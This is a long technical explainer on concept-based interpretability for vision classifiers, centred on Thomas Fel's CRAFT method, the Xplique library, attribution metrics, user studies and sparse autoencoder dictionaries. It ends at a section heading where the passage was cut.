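# Thomas Fel's concept extraction for vision models: CRAFT, Xplique and their successors

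## Background: from heatmaps to concepts, and the Xplique library

Concept extraction is a set of techniques for describing what a neural network has learned in terms a person can recognise. For a network that classifies photographs, researchers separate the numbers the network computes internally into recurring patterns called concepts, such as fur, grass or a saw blade. They then measure how much the network's output depends on each concept. Concept extraction is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Much of the work on it began as a response to the limits of an older tool, the heatmap.

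Thomas Fel has developed several of the best-known concept methods for vision models. He did his doctorate with Thomas Serre, a visual neuroscientist at Brown University, while working at ANITI, Toulouse's artificial intelligence institute. He then spent almost two years as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and in early 2026 he left for Goodfire, an interpretability research company. In an interview with Lang (2026) in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, he said he aims to turn a trained model's weights into a minimal description of its computation, compact enough for a researcher to inspect, criticise and use to understand the model's predictions.

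### What a classifier computes, and how a heatmap is made

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A vision classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and many layers then set the negative results to zero. The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

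An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for an image or part of an image. ResNet50, a standard network in this literature, ends its main series of layers with 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid over the image. A network can be written as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns an image x into an activation and h turns the activation into class scores. Stacking the activations of many images or crops, one per row, gives the matrix A from which concepts are extracted.

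Attribution methods score each region of the input image by its contribution to the output, and a colour scale turns the scores into a heatmap. There are two main ways to compute the scores.

One family of heatmap methods uses gradients. Saliency, the earliest of these, computes how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This takes little compute, since a single backward pass through the network covers every pixel. However, it describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, and the gradients of large vision models are known to be noisy. Later methods try to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several slightly altered copies of the image, and Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer, which gives a smoother but coarser map.

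The alternative is to cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, while RISE applies many random masks and assigns importance to the regions that were visible when the score stayed high. These methods don't need access to the network's internals, but they require running the network many times. Their results also depend a good deal on the choice of baseline, which is what fills the covered area.

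### The astronaut and the shovel

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Fel's main concept method, opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, labels it "shovel". The RISE heatmap marks the pixels that mattered for this label, but a person looking at it still cannot tell why the model chose "shovel". The heatmap shows what the paper calls the "where" but not the "what".

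CRAFT found two influential concepts in the same picture and located each one. One was dirt, which is common in ImageNet's photographs of shovels. The authors interpreted the other as the ski pants people wear to clear snow from a driveway. Their explanation is that the network matched the astronaut's suit to ski pants, probably because its training images included no space suits. This is only one picture, and the authors named the concepts themselves by looking at example crops. Still, the explanation names a pattern, which no heatmap can do, and a researcher could test it by showing the network more people in padded trousers.

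### Two predecessors: TCAV and ACE

Concepts had entered the field in 2018, when Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user picks a concept, such as stripes, and collects one set of images with it and one without. TCAV uses the activations of the two sets to find a direction in activation space that points towards "more stripes". It then measures how the class score changes as an activation moves slightly along that direction. If the score for "zebra" tends to rise, stripes matter to the class.

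In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object that TCAV requires someone to curate a labelled set of images for every concept, and that it relies on gradients, which get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. The labelling requirement is the more serious problem for anyone investigating an unexpected error, because TCAV can only test ideas the user already has, and few people would have thought to collect photographs of ski pants to explain the astronaut error.

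ACE, by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues, removed the need for labels. As Fel and colleagues describe it, ACE cuts images of one class into segments, resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the surrounding space with a baseline value, and computes the activations. It then clusters similar activations and treats each cluster as a concept. Because some clusters contain only stray background, a clean-up step discards outliers, including clusters whose segments all come from a single image.

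ACE showed that automatic concept discovery was feasible, but it assigns each segment to only one cluster, so a patch showing both a hand and a saw handle has to count as one or the other. The user must also choose the layer in advance. The clean-up may discard something the network uses, and the filler around each segment may distort the activations. CRAFT addresses these problems by using ordinary rectangular crops and replacing clustering with matrix factorization.

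### Xplique as a working tool

Fel started Xplique as a side project during his doctorate, and members of DEEL, a Toulouse research project on dependable AI, helped him extend it. *Xplique: A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a free, MIT-licensed Python library for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, that could also interface with PyTorch, scikit-learn and Theano. PyTorch users already had a comparable library, Captum.

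The 2022 version had three modules. The attribution module reimplemented more than 14 heatmap methods for images, tabular data and time series, and included metrics for evaluating the results. The concepts module offered TCAV. The feature visualization module synthesised images that strongly excite a chosen part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction in activation space. A user can extract a concept direction with the concepts module and then generate an image of it with the feature visualization module.

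Feature visualization worked poorly on large modern networks, where it tended to produce high-frequency noise. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, and Xplique now includes it. MACO describes an image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at its average over natural photographs, so only the phases (how the waves line up) can change. It then follows the gradient to adjust the phases so that the image activates the chosen concept direction as strongly as possible.

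Computing and scoring a heatmap takes a few lines of code:

1. Load a trained model, a batch of images and their labels. DEEL recommends a model that outputs logits, because a softmax probability for one class also depends on the scores of all the others.
2. Create an explainer, for example `GradCAM(model)`, and call it on the images and labels. It returns a heatmap for each image.
3. Create a metric with `Deletion(model, inputs, labels)` and call it on the heatmaps. It returns a single score.

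Deletion tests whether the regions that the heatmap ranks highest support the prediction. The metric replaces the top-ranked pixels with the baseline, runs the network again and records the class score, then repeats this with the next group of pixels until none of the original image is left. According to DEEL's *Deletion* page, the default is ten steps with a baseline of zero. The result is the area under the curve of recorded scores, and lower is better. Suppose the probability of "dog" starts at 0.9 and the test takes four equal steps. A heatmap that makes it fall to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 has an area of about 0.21. One that makes it fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 has an area of about 0.54, so it is worse at showing what the network used. Insertion starts from the baseline alone and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better.

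The way a heatmap is prepared and the model output being tracked can both change the result. Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, so two heatmaps that look quite different can get the same score. For methods that give negative values to some pixels, DEEL warns against taking absolute values first, because this changes the order. Deletion was designed to track probabilities, but Xplique adds no softmax unless the user asks for it. DEEL notes on its *API* page on metrics that this choice affects which methods rank best.

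### Why a convincing heatmap can be wrong

People judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what they themselves would look at, but a heatmap can pass this test and still misrepresent the network. A network that labels a photo "dog" may have relied on the lawn, while the attribution method highlighted the dog for reasons unrelated to the network's computation. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this problem by progressively replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change drastically as the weights are replaced. Some methods kept producing much the same heatmap, so their output depended mainly on the photograph. User studies, covered in the next section, also cast doubt on how much heatmaps help in practice.

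In *Back to the Baseline*, a 2025 paper with Fel as senior author, Picard, Boissin and colleagues show a weakness in deletion and insertion, the tests meant to replace human impressions with measurement. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet50, and repeated the deletion test with different baselines (the content that replaces deleted pixels), including zeros, average colours, added noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the right one.

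The paper proves that the problem arises even in a linear model, so the complexity of deep networks is not its cause. In this model, the score is a sum of pixel values xᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢ. Setting pixel i to zero removes xᵢwᵢ from the score. The best order of deletion therefore follows xᵢwᵢ, which favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, along with Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion. If the baseline instead adds random noise to the pixel, the score changes by the noise times wᵢ. This change doesn't depend on the pixel's own value, so the optimal methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which use only the gradient. Xplique's default baseline of zero therefore affects which methods rank best, at least in the linear case.

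Insertion rankings were much steadier across baselines. Picard and colleagues explain this by noting that, on average, about 80% of the insertion score accumulated on images unlike anything in the training data, because the test begins with a picture made entirely of filler. The score may mostly reflect how the network handles strange inputs, so insertion's steadier rankings don't necessarily make it the better metric. Deletion accumulates most of its score on fairly normal images, so they consider it the more promising test, provided that the baseline really removes information.

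That condition is hard to meet, because the baselines that removed the most information also produced the least natural images. Filling the gap with a generative model does not solve this either. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, deletion will cover the snow first, and the generative model will put it back. The paper proposes using MACO to synthesise, for each network, an image that brings the activations of the penultimate layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the fixed baselines, though the optimisation cannot guarantee the best image. This is a reason for Xplique users to run deletion with several baselines and to distrust a ranking that holds for only one of them.

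### What has changed since 2022

ANITI (2024) announced a PyTorch wrapper for Xplique, along with support for object detection and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel). Version 1.3.0, released in October 2023, added CRAFT for both TensorFlow and PyTorch (*Release Note v1.3.0*). A newer module explains a prediction by retrieving similar or contrasting examples from a dataset. The metrics now include randomization tests, based on the work of Adebayo and colleagues, which check whether an attribution method depends on the network's weights.

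PyTorch support remains partial. The table gives the position in April 2026, from DEEL's *Xplique* project page.

| Module | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | All 18 listed methods | 13 methods; Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backprop, Deconvolution and FEM are missing |
| Metrics | All 13 | All 13 |
| Concepts | TCAV, CRAFT | CRAFT |
| Feature visualization | All, including MACO | None |

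ACE was still marked as work in progress. A PyTorch user following the steps above would start with Saliency or RISE instead of Grad-CAM, wrap the model in `TorchWrapper`, and reorder the image arrays so the colour channels come last.

The current release of Xplique is 2.0.2, of 25 September 2026, according to the download tracker pepy.tech. Version 1.3.1, from November 2023, still made up 78% of downloads over the last quarter, against 7% for 2.0.2, though many of those downloads may come from automated systems. The version matters for anyone copying older tutorials. Before the 2.0 series, DEEL warned that some methods might misbehave with Keras 3, the interface that TensorFlow has used since version 2.16, and recommended TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier. Running a known example first can show whether an installation is affected.

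## Explaining one class with CRAFT

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) takes a trained classifier and one of its classes. It lists concepts for that class, ranks them by importance and shows where each appears in an image. The user supplies images and picks a layer, but doesn't need to label concepts. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from a ResNet50 that looked to them like the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

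### From photographs to a dictionary

The user starts by collecting images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not the network is right. The aim is to explain the network, and using only correct predictions would leave out the mistakes that often expose a bias. For example, the "shovel" set would include the astronaut photograph but not a photograph of a real shovel that the network classifies as a broom.

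CRAFT then cuts random rectangular crops from these images and resizes them to the network's input size. Unlike ACE's segments, these crops need no filler, and developers already train most modern networks on cropped images to add variety.

Next, CRAFT computes the activations of each crop. In a convolutional network, it averages them over the grid of image positions, so each crop becomes a single list of numbers that forms one row of the matrix A.

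Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates A by a product of two smaller matrices, Z and D. Each row of D, the dictionary, is one concept. Each row of Z is the code of one crop, meaning the amount of each concept it contains. With n crops, p numbers per activation and r concepts, Z has n rows and r columns, and D has r rows and p columns. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. The algorithm looks for the Z and D that minimise

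½‖A − ZD‖², with every entry of Z and D zero or more,

where ‖A − ZD‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two sides.

Because the numbers cannot be negative, concepts add together and cannot cancel each other out. This constraint also tends to make many entries zero, so a few concepts are usually enough to describe a crop. A crop can also contain several concepts, which ACE's clusters did not allow.

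Finding the best pair of matrices is too hard in general, so the solver improves Z while holding D fixed, then improves D while holding Z fixed, and repeats. This reaches a good solution, but a different starting point may lead to a different one. Fel and colleagues were reassured by the low variance between their runs, but they measured the variance of deletion and insertion scores, which can be similar even when the concepts differ.

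To see what a concept represents, the user looks at the crops with the highest codes for it. As a check, Fel and colleagues ran the procedure on a ResNet50 with random weights. The resulting "chain saw" concepts mostly grouped crops by colour, so the recognisable parts found earlier depended on what the network had learned.

### Reading a new image

Once the dictionary is fixed, CRAFT can describe any new image by finding the non-negative codes that best reproduce its activation. This is a non-negative least squares problem, which is quick to solve, and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

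Suppose each activation has only three numbers and the dictionary holds two concepts, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). A new image has the activation (3, 2, 3), which is three times the first concept plus the second, so its codes are 3 and 1.

Suppose also that the rest of the network multiplies the three numbers by the weights 1, 0.5 and 0 and adds the results. The class score is then 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. One unit of either concept adds 1 to the score, so the first concept contributes 3 and the second contributes 1.

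Concepts rarely reconstruct a real activation exactly. An activation of (4, 2, 2) would also get the codes 3 and 1, because (3, 2, 3) is the closest match that these two concepts can produce. But the network's score for the original activation is 5, and the concepts account for only 4. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem in general in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. Concept scores explain the prediction made from the reconstructed activation, which may differ from the original prediction. They prove that if the rest of the network is linear, the contributions and a constant add up exactly to the reconstructed score. The amount by which that score can differ from the original one depends on the reconstruction error and on how sharply the output responds to changes in the activation.

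### Ranking concepts with Sobol indices

A concept can be visible in a class's images and still have little effect on the network's output. CRAFT measures a concept's importance with total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs.

CRAFT multiplies each code by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and rebuilds the activation from the masked codes. It then runs the rest of the network and records the class score Y. After many repetitions, it computes the index for concept i:

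Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every mask except concept i's is held fixed. The index is called "total" because it includes joint effects, such as when a blade raises the score only if a hand is also present.

In the example, Y = 3M₁ + M₂. A uniform mask has a variance of 1/12, so the first concept contributes 9/12 to the variance of Y and the second contributes 1/12. Dividing by the total, 10/12, gives Sobol indices of 0.9 and 0.1.

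The concepts contributed 3 and 1 to the score, but their Sobol indices have a ratio of nine to one because variance squares the differences. The indices are therefore safer for ranking concepts than for estimating their shares of the score. They also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. If the second weight were −0.5, the second concept would lower the score by 1 and its index would still be 0.1.

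Sobol indices use large changes to the codes and, unlike TCAV, need no gradients. To compare the two, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance on 100,000 ImageNet images and repeated the test with five random seeds. When they ranked concepts by Sobol index rather than by TCAV, the class score fell faster as they removed concepts and rose faster as they added them back. The comparison somewhat favours Sobol indices, since both the index and the test shrink codes towards zero.

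### Splitting an unclear concept

Some concepts look jumbled. Near the end of a classifier, the activations of images from the same class become increasingly similar, so distinct patterns can merge into one concept. ACE, which works at a single layer, had no way to separate them.

CRAFT selects the 10% of crops with the highest codes for the unclear concept, computes their activations at an earlier layer and runs NMF again. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can split further in the same way. The user has to decide which concepts to split and which earlier layer to try.

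Fel and colleagues tested 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people to see whether sub-concepts are easier to understand than the original concepts. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.18). Lay people improved from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was barely significant (p = 0.043).

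In another task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the broader concept. Both groups of participants picked the sub-concept about three times out of four. This is good evidence that the sub-concepts look more uniform, but some preference for them was to be expected because the crop always came from the sub-concept.

### Locating a concept in the image

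The codes measure how much of a concept an image contains, but they don't show where it is. To locate the concept, CRAFT applies an ordinary attribution method to the code instead of the class score. This produces a heatmap for the concept "saw blade" rather than for the class "chain saw".

Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM require computing how a code changes when a pixel changes. The pixel's effect on the activation is easy to compute, but the activation's effect on the code is harder because the code comes from an iterative solver instead of a formula. The standard algebraic shortcut, the pseudo-inverse, doesn't enforce the constraint that codes can't be negative.

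Implicit differentiation gets round this by using the conditions that every finished solution satisfies. If a code is positive, a slight change to it cannot reduce the error. If a code is zero, raising it cannot reduce the error either. These conditions can be written as an equation F(Z, A) = 0. When A changes a little, Z has to change in a way that keeps F at zero, so

∂Z/∂A = −(∂F/∂Z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂A.

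In addition to Z, the full version includes the dictionary and extra variables that track the non-negativity rule. In the three-number example, the first code is the average of the activation's first and third numbers, so raising the first number by 0.2 raises the code by 0.1.

Methods that cover parts of the image, such as Occlusion, don't need this step because they can solve for the codes again each time they cover a region.

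### Does CRAFT help people predict the network?

A user may learn nothing about the network from an explanation that looks sensible. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that tests for this by asking participants to predict the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Each participant has three training sessions. In each, they see five images with the network's predictions and, depending on their group, an explanation for each. They then predict the network's output on seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, combined over the three sessions. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. A control group sees heatmaps unrelated to the network, to check whether having any picture to study makes people more attentive.

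The benchmark has three scenarios:

- **Husky versus wolf.** The network relies on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants have to discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The network separates two plant families that a non-expert cannot tell apart by leaf shape.
- **Kit fox versus red fox.** An ImageNet network often confuses the two species, and participants have to work out when it will fail.

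The researchers chose images for the husky and fox tasks so that the network misclassified half of them. Someone who only named the right animal would therefore do badly.

The 2021 study tested six heatmap methods on 1,150 online participants. Fel and colleagues later ran ACE and CRAFT through the same procedure, with 22 to 32 people per condition, and compared the results with the earlier ones. They also tested a version of CRAFT without the concept heatmaps.

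| Explanation | Husky vs wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT did well on huskies and wolves, where its users correctly predicted the network's output about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT users were about one percentage point more accurate than people using the best heatmaps, a difference too small to mean much with groups of this size.

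On foxes, CRAFT users were right only 52% of the time, against 60% without explanations. This is a problem for the argument behind CRAFT. Colin and colleagues had found that heatmaps helped least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, as they do with foxes. They attributed this to heatmaps showing where the important regions are but not which features there the model uses. CRAFT was designed to show those features, but it didn't help users on foxes either.

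In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel also considers whether the problem lies partly in the networks. If a network relies on patterns that people don't use, even an accurate explanation may be hard to learn from. He explores training networks to reason more like people. The fox result is compatible with this idea, but one pair of classes isn't enough to show whether it is right.

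### Independent tests

Two research groups have compared CRAFT with their own methods, and both found that their own did better. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the utility benchmark with 465 participants, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their method, which covers image regions to check which ones drive an internal feature, scored higher than CRAFT in all three scenarios. The difference was statistically significant in the husky-wolf and otter-beaver scenarios but not in the fox scenario, where no method beat the baseline.

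The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed in difficulty. Without explanations, participants in the new study predicted the fox network's output correctly 84% to 89% of the time, compared with about 60% in the original. The fox task must have been much easier in the new study, which left less room for an explanation to help. The husky baselines were closer, at 66% to 70% in the new study and 56% to 66% in the original.

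In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's predictions stay the same when it runs on CRAFT's reconstructed activations. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced each activation with CRAFT's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", only 40% of the images kept their correct label. For the other 60%, CRAFT's concepts would explain a prediction that the network did not make on the original image. Other classes kept more of their correct labels, and some kept all of them, though the probabilities could still shift.

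FACE adds a penalty to NMF for any change in the network's predictions. On ImageNet with the same network, it scored 0.89 in a test that removes the most important concepts first, against 0.75 for CRAFT (higher is better). The penalty trains FACE to preserve predictions, so its advantage on this kind of test is not surprising. Bhusal and colleagues ran no user study, and Colin and colleagues had found that deletion scores did not predict which heatmaps helped people. FACE may therefore be more faithful to the network than CRAFT without helping users more.

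Before interpreting the concepts, a CRAFT user can run the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and count how many predictions change. If many change, the dictionary has lost information that the network uses.

Researchers also use CRAFT as a measuring tool. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) applies the official code to pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. Any error in CRAFT's reconstruction would carry over into studies like this one.

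### What the user has to supply

CRAFT requires activations that are never negative. Networks that end each block by setting negative numbers to zero meet this condition, but many vision transformers do not. CRAFT also needs enough images of the class for NMF to find recurring patterns, which rules out some applications where data is scarce.

The user also chooses the number of concepts. Too few can merge unrelated patterns into one concept, and too many may split one pattern into several. Bhusal and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 50 for FACE and found that its scores improved little beyond 25. This somewhat supports CRAFT's usual setting of 25, although it doesn't show that people find that number easiest to understand.

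Crops only roughly match the parts of an object. A rectangle around a dog's ear also contains some background, and if ears and grass often appear together, NMF may combine them into one concept. Looking at the concept heatmap as well as the crops can help the user notice this.

CRAFT returns crops and numbers, and the user has to name the concepts. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and that naming them can introduce confirmation bias. For a network that recognises rabbits, CRAFT's top-ranked concept looked like the head, while FACE's was body fur. Even if the head seems the more natural answer to a person, that is no evidence that the network relies on it. A user who suspects that a name is wrong can edit a photograph to remove the named part and check whether the concept's code falls.

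## Choosing a decomposition and making it repeatable

CRAFT finds concepts with NMF, ACE uses clustering, and other methods use principal component analysis (PCA) or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that all four techniques look for a dictionary D and codes Z that minimise the same reconstruction error, ‖A − ZD‖², and differ only in the constraints they put on Z and D.

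### Four constraints and their costs

K-means, the clustering algorithm in ACE, assigns each activation to only one concept. Each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the reconstruction of an activation is the centre of its cluster. Reconstructions stay close to real activations, but they cannot represent a mixture of concepts.

PCA requires the concepts to be perpendicular to each other but doesn't constrain the codes. No other dictionary of the same size reconstructs the activations better. However, PCA finds directions in which the activations vary, so if every photograph of a dog shows the head, the head adds little variation and PCA may miss it. Its concepts can also cancel each other out, and the reconstructed activations are sometimes negative at a layer where the network's own activations never are.

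NMF allows mixtures but no cancelling. It reconstructs slightly less well than PCA, and it needs activations that are never negative.

An SAE computes the codes with a small neural network and allows only a few of them to be non-zero. It can handle far more data than the other three, but its concepts change from run to run.

Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each.

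| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of codes equal to zero | "Stability" (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The last column measures how much the concepts differ when they are extracted from different subsets of the images, so a lower number means a more stable method. The 2025 results later in this section use a scale on which a higher number means more stability.

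NMF is slightly less accurate than PCA but much more stable. The methods ranked the same on two other networks. These numbers don't show that people find NMF's concepts easier to understand; that claim rests on earlier user studies.

### Importance scores as attribution

The 2023 paper applies heatmap formulas to codes instead of pixels. It treats the codes as the input, multiplies them by the dictionary and passes the result through the rest of the network. In this setup, TCAV is the gradient of the class score with respect to a code, and CRAFT's Sobol indices are another attribution method. The paper derives seven more scores from existing heatmap methods.

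In the three-number example from the previous section, the codes were 3 and 1, and one unit of either concept added 1 to the class score. The plain gradient is therefore 1 for both concepts, so they rank equally. Multiplying each gradient by its code gives 3 and 1, the amounts the two concepts contribute to the score of 4.

Three other methods rank the concepts in the same order:

- Occlusion sets one code to zero at a time and records the drop in the score, which is 3 for the first concept and 1 for the second.
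- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient on the way from zero codes to the real ones, then multiplies by the codes. It also gives 3 and 1.
- RISE averages the score over random masks that leave the concept in place, which gives 3.5 and 2.5.

Fel and colleagues prove that these three methods and gradient times input are optimal on three tests when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. Two of the tests are concept versions of deletion and insertion. The third removes random groups of concepts and checks whether the drop in the score matches their total importance.

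The proof requires a linear output. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations plus a constant, so each concept adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. Removing concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest therefore gives the lowest possible score at every step.

At earlier layers, concepts can interact. Suppose a network adds 3 to the class score if it detects a wheel or a headlight, and 1 if it detects a road. In a picture with all three, Occlusion gives the wheel and the headlight no importance, because removing either one alone changes nothing. The road ranks first, although removing the wheel and the headlight together would lower the score from 4 to 1.

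Sobol indices are not among the four optimal scores because they don't measure whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. At the penultimate layer, gradient times input is a sensible default, since it does as well as RISE and needs only one backward pass.

### Grouping images by strategy

Each image has its own importance scores, so the scores can show that a network recognises one class in several ways. Fel and colleagues define a concept's prevalence as how often it is the most important concept in an image, and its reliability as the network's accuracy on those images. Their strategic cluster graph plots each image as a point coloured by its most important concept and places images with similar importance scores close together.

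For the class "lemon", peel texture was the top concept in about 90% of the images. When the top concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time, though that figure comes from at most a tenth of the images. The graph also helped explain errors. The network had labelled an orange as a lemon, apparently because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. A website called Lens shows these graphs for every ImageNet class.

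### Concepts that people choose in advance

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) extends the 2023 framework to these models. Such a model also has a dictionary, with one direction per labelled concept, but human labels, rather than reconstruction error, determine the directions.

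In both cases, the activations that a dictionary can build from non-negative amounts of its concepts form a cone. (PCA is an exception, because its codes can be negative.) A researcher can then measure "coverage", the share of the directions people chose that lie inside the cone of an automatically extracted dictionary.

Coverage is misleading on its own. On ResNet50 activations from ImageNet, an untrained SAE with random weights had a coverage of 0.87, compared with 0.17 for a trained one, because random directions spread out into a wide cone. The trained SAE's codes predicted the human-labelled concepts much better, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction captures) of 0.71, compared with 0.32. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together.

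### Sparse autoencoders and large models

CRAFT decomposes one class at a time. Decomposing everything a large model represents takes far more data. DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each patch. The 1.28 million images in ImageNet produce more than 250 million activations.

An SAE can handle this because it trains on small batches, like other neural networks. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets most of the results to zero to produce the code. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest numbers. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary to reconstruct the activation, and training adjusts the encoder and dictionary together to reduce the reconstruction error. The dictionary usually has more concepts than an activation has numbers.

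Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of four large vision models better than NMF variants did at the same sparsity. They also trained each SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and got quite different dictionaries.

To measure this, they paired each concept in one dictionary with one in the other, choosing the pairing that made the pairs as similar as possible overall:

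Stability(D, D′) = max over pairings π of (1/k) Σᵢ cos(Dᵢ, D′π(i))

Here k is the number of concepts. The cosine is 1 when two concepts point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so higher is better, unlike in the 2023 table. The tests also differ, since the earlier paper changed the images and this one changed the seed.

A TopK SAE on DINOv2 scored 0.542. The blog post *Archetypal SAEs* (2025) describes scores of this size as meaning that each retraining replaces almost half of the SAE's concepts. The average alone doesn't show that, because it would be the same if every concept had shifted moderately. Either way, a researcher who describes a concept from one run may not find it in the next.

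### Building concepts from real activations

The authors' remedy is the archetypal SAE, in which every concept must be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA, where each row of W is non-negative and adds up to 1.

For instance, equal weights on the activations (3, 2, 3) and (1, 4, 1) give the concept (2, 3, 2). In an ordinary SAE, a concept can point in any direction, even one far from any data. Ruling those directions out is meant to make the concepts differ less between runs.

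With 2,000 concepts and 250 million activations, W would need 500 billion weights. K-means clustering therefore first reduces A to a much smaller matrix C of 32,000 cluster centres (centroids). Training changes W but leaves C fixed.

Centroids are themselves averages, so they miss the most extreme activations, and a dictionary built strictly from them reconstructs less well. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each concept:

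D = WC + Λ, where no row of Λ is longer than a chosen limit δ.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries. Even for identical data, this bound is no tighter than the one implied by the concepts' bounded length, so the evidence for stability is experimental.

The table shows the results for DINOv2. Semi-NMF is a variant of NMF that accepts negative activations.

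| Measure | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE | Semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², in % (higher is better) | 89.5 | 89.3 | 67.4 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.542 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| Coherence (lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Object recovery (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as Semi-NMF and reconstructed almost as well as TopK.

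A separate test with small dictionaries measured object recovery. It used collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary exactly as many concepts as there were objects in the set. The test checked whether each object's presence could be predicted from a single concept. TopK scored 0.81, but the baseline is high. With 20 objects and four in each collage, a concept that never responds is right 80% of the time. The rise to 0.94 is therefore a substantial improvement.

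Coherence is the cosine between the two most similar concepts in a dictionary. The archetypal SAE has a coherence of 0.973, so at least two of its concepts are close to duplicates. Because coherence depends only on the most similar pair, it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are.

Another test measured how closely the concepts match the directions a classifier uses for its classes. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, TopK scored about 0.17 at every dictionary size. The relaxed archetypal SAE, with δ = 1, scored 0.56 with 32,000 concepts but only 0.12 with 512, and it was still behind TopK at about 1,000. The strict version, with δ = 0, beat TopK at every size, so the poor results came from combining a small dictionary with a loose constraint.

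Rocchi and colleagues later compared six kinds of SAE with a bottleneck model trained on bird photographs, and no design was best on every measure. On ResNet50, two older designs covered about 0.73 of the human-chosen directions, while the archetypal SAE covered 0.54. The archetypal SAE was slightly better at matching the most active concepts in each image.

### Whether the runs were independent

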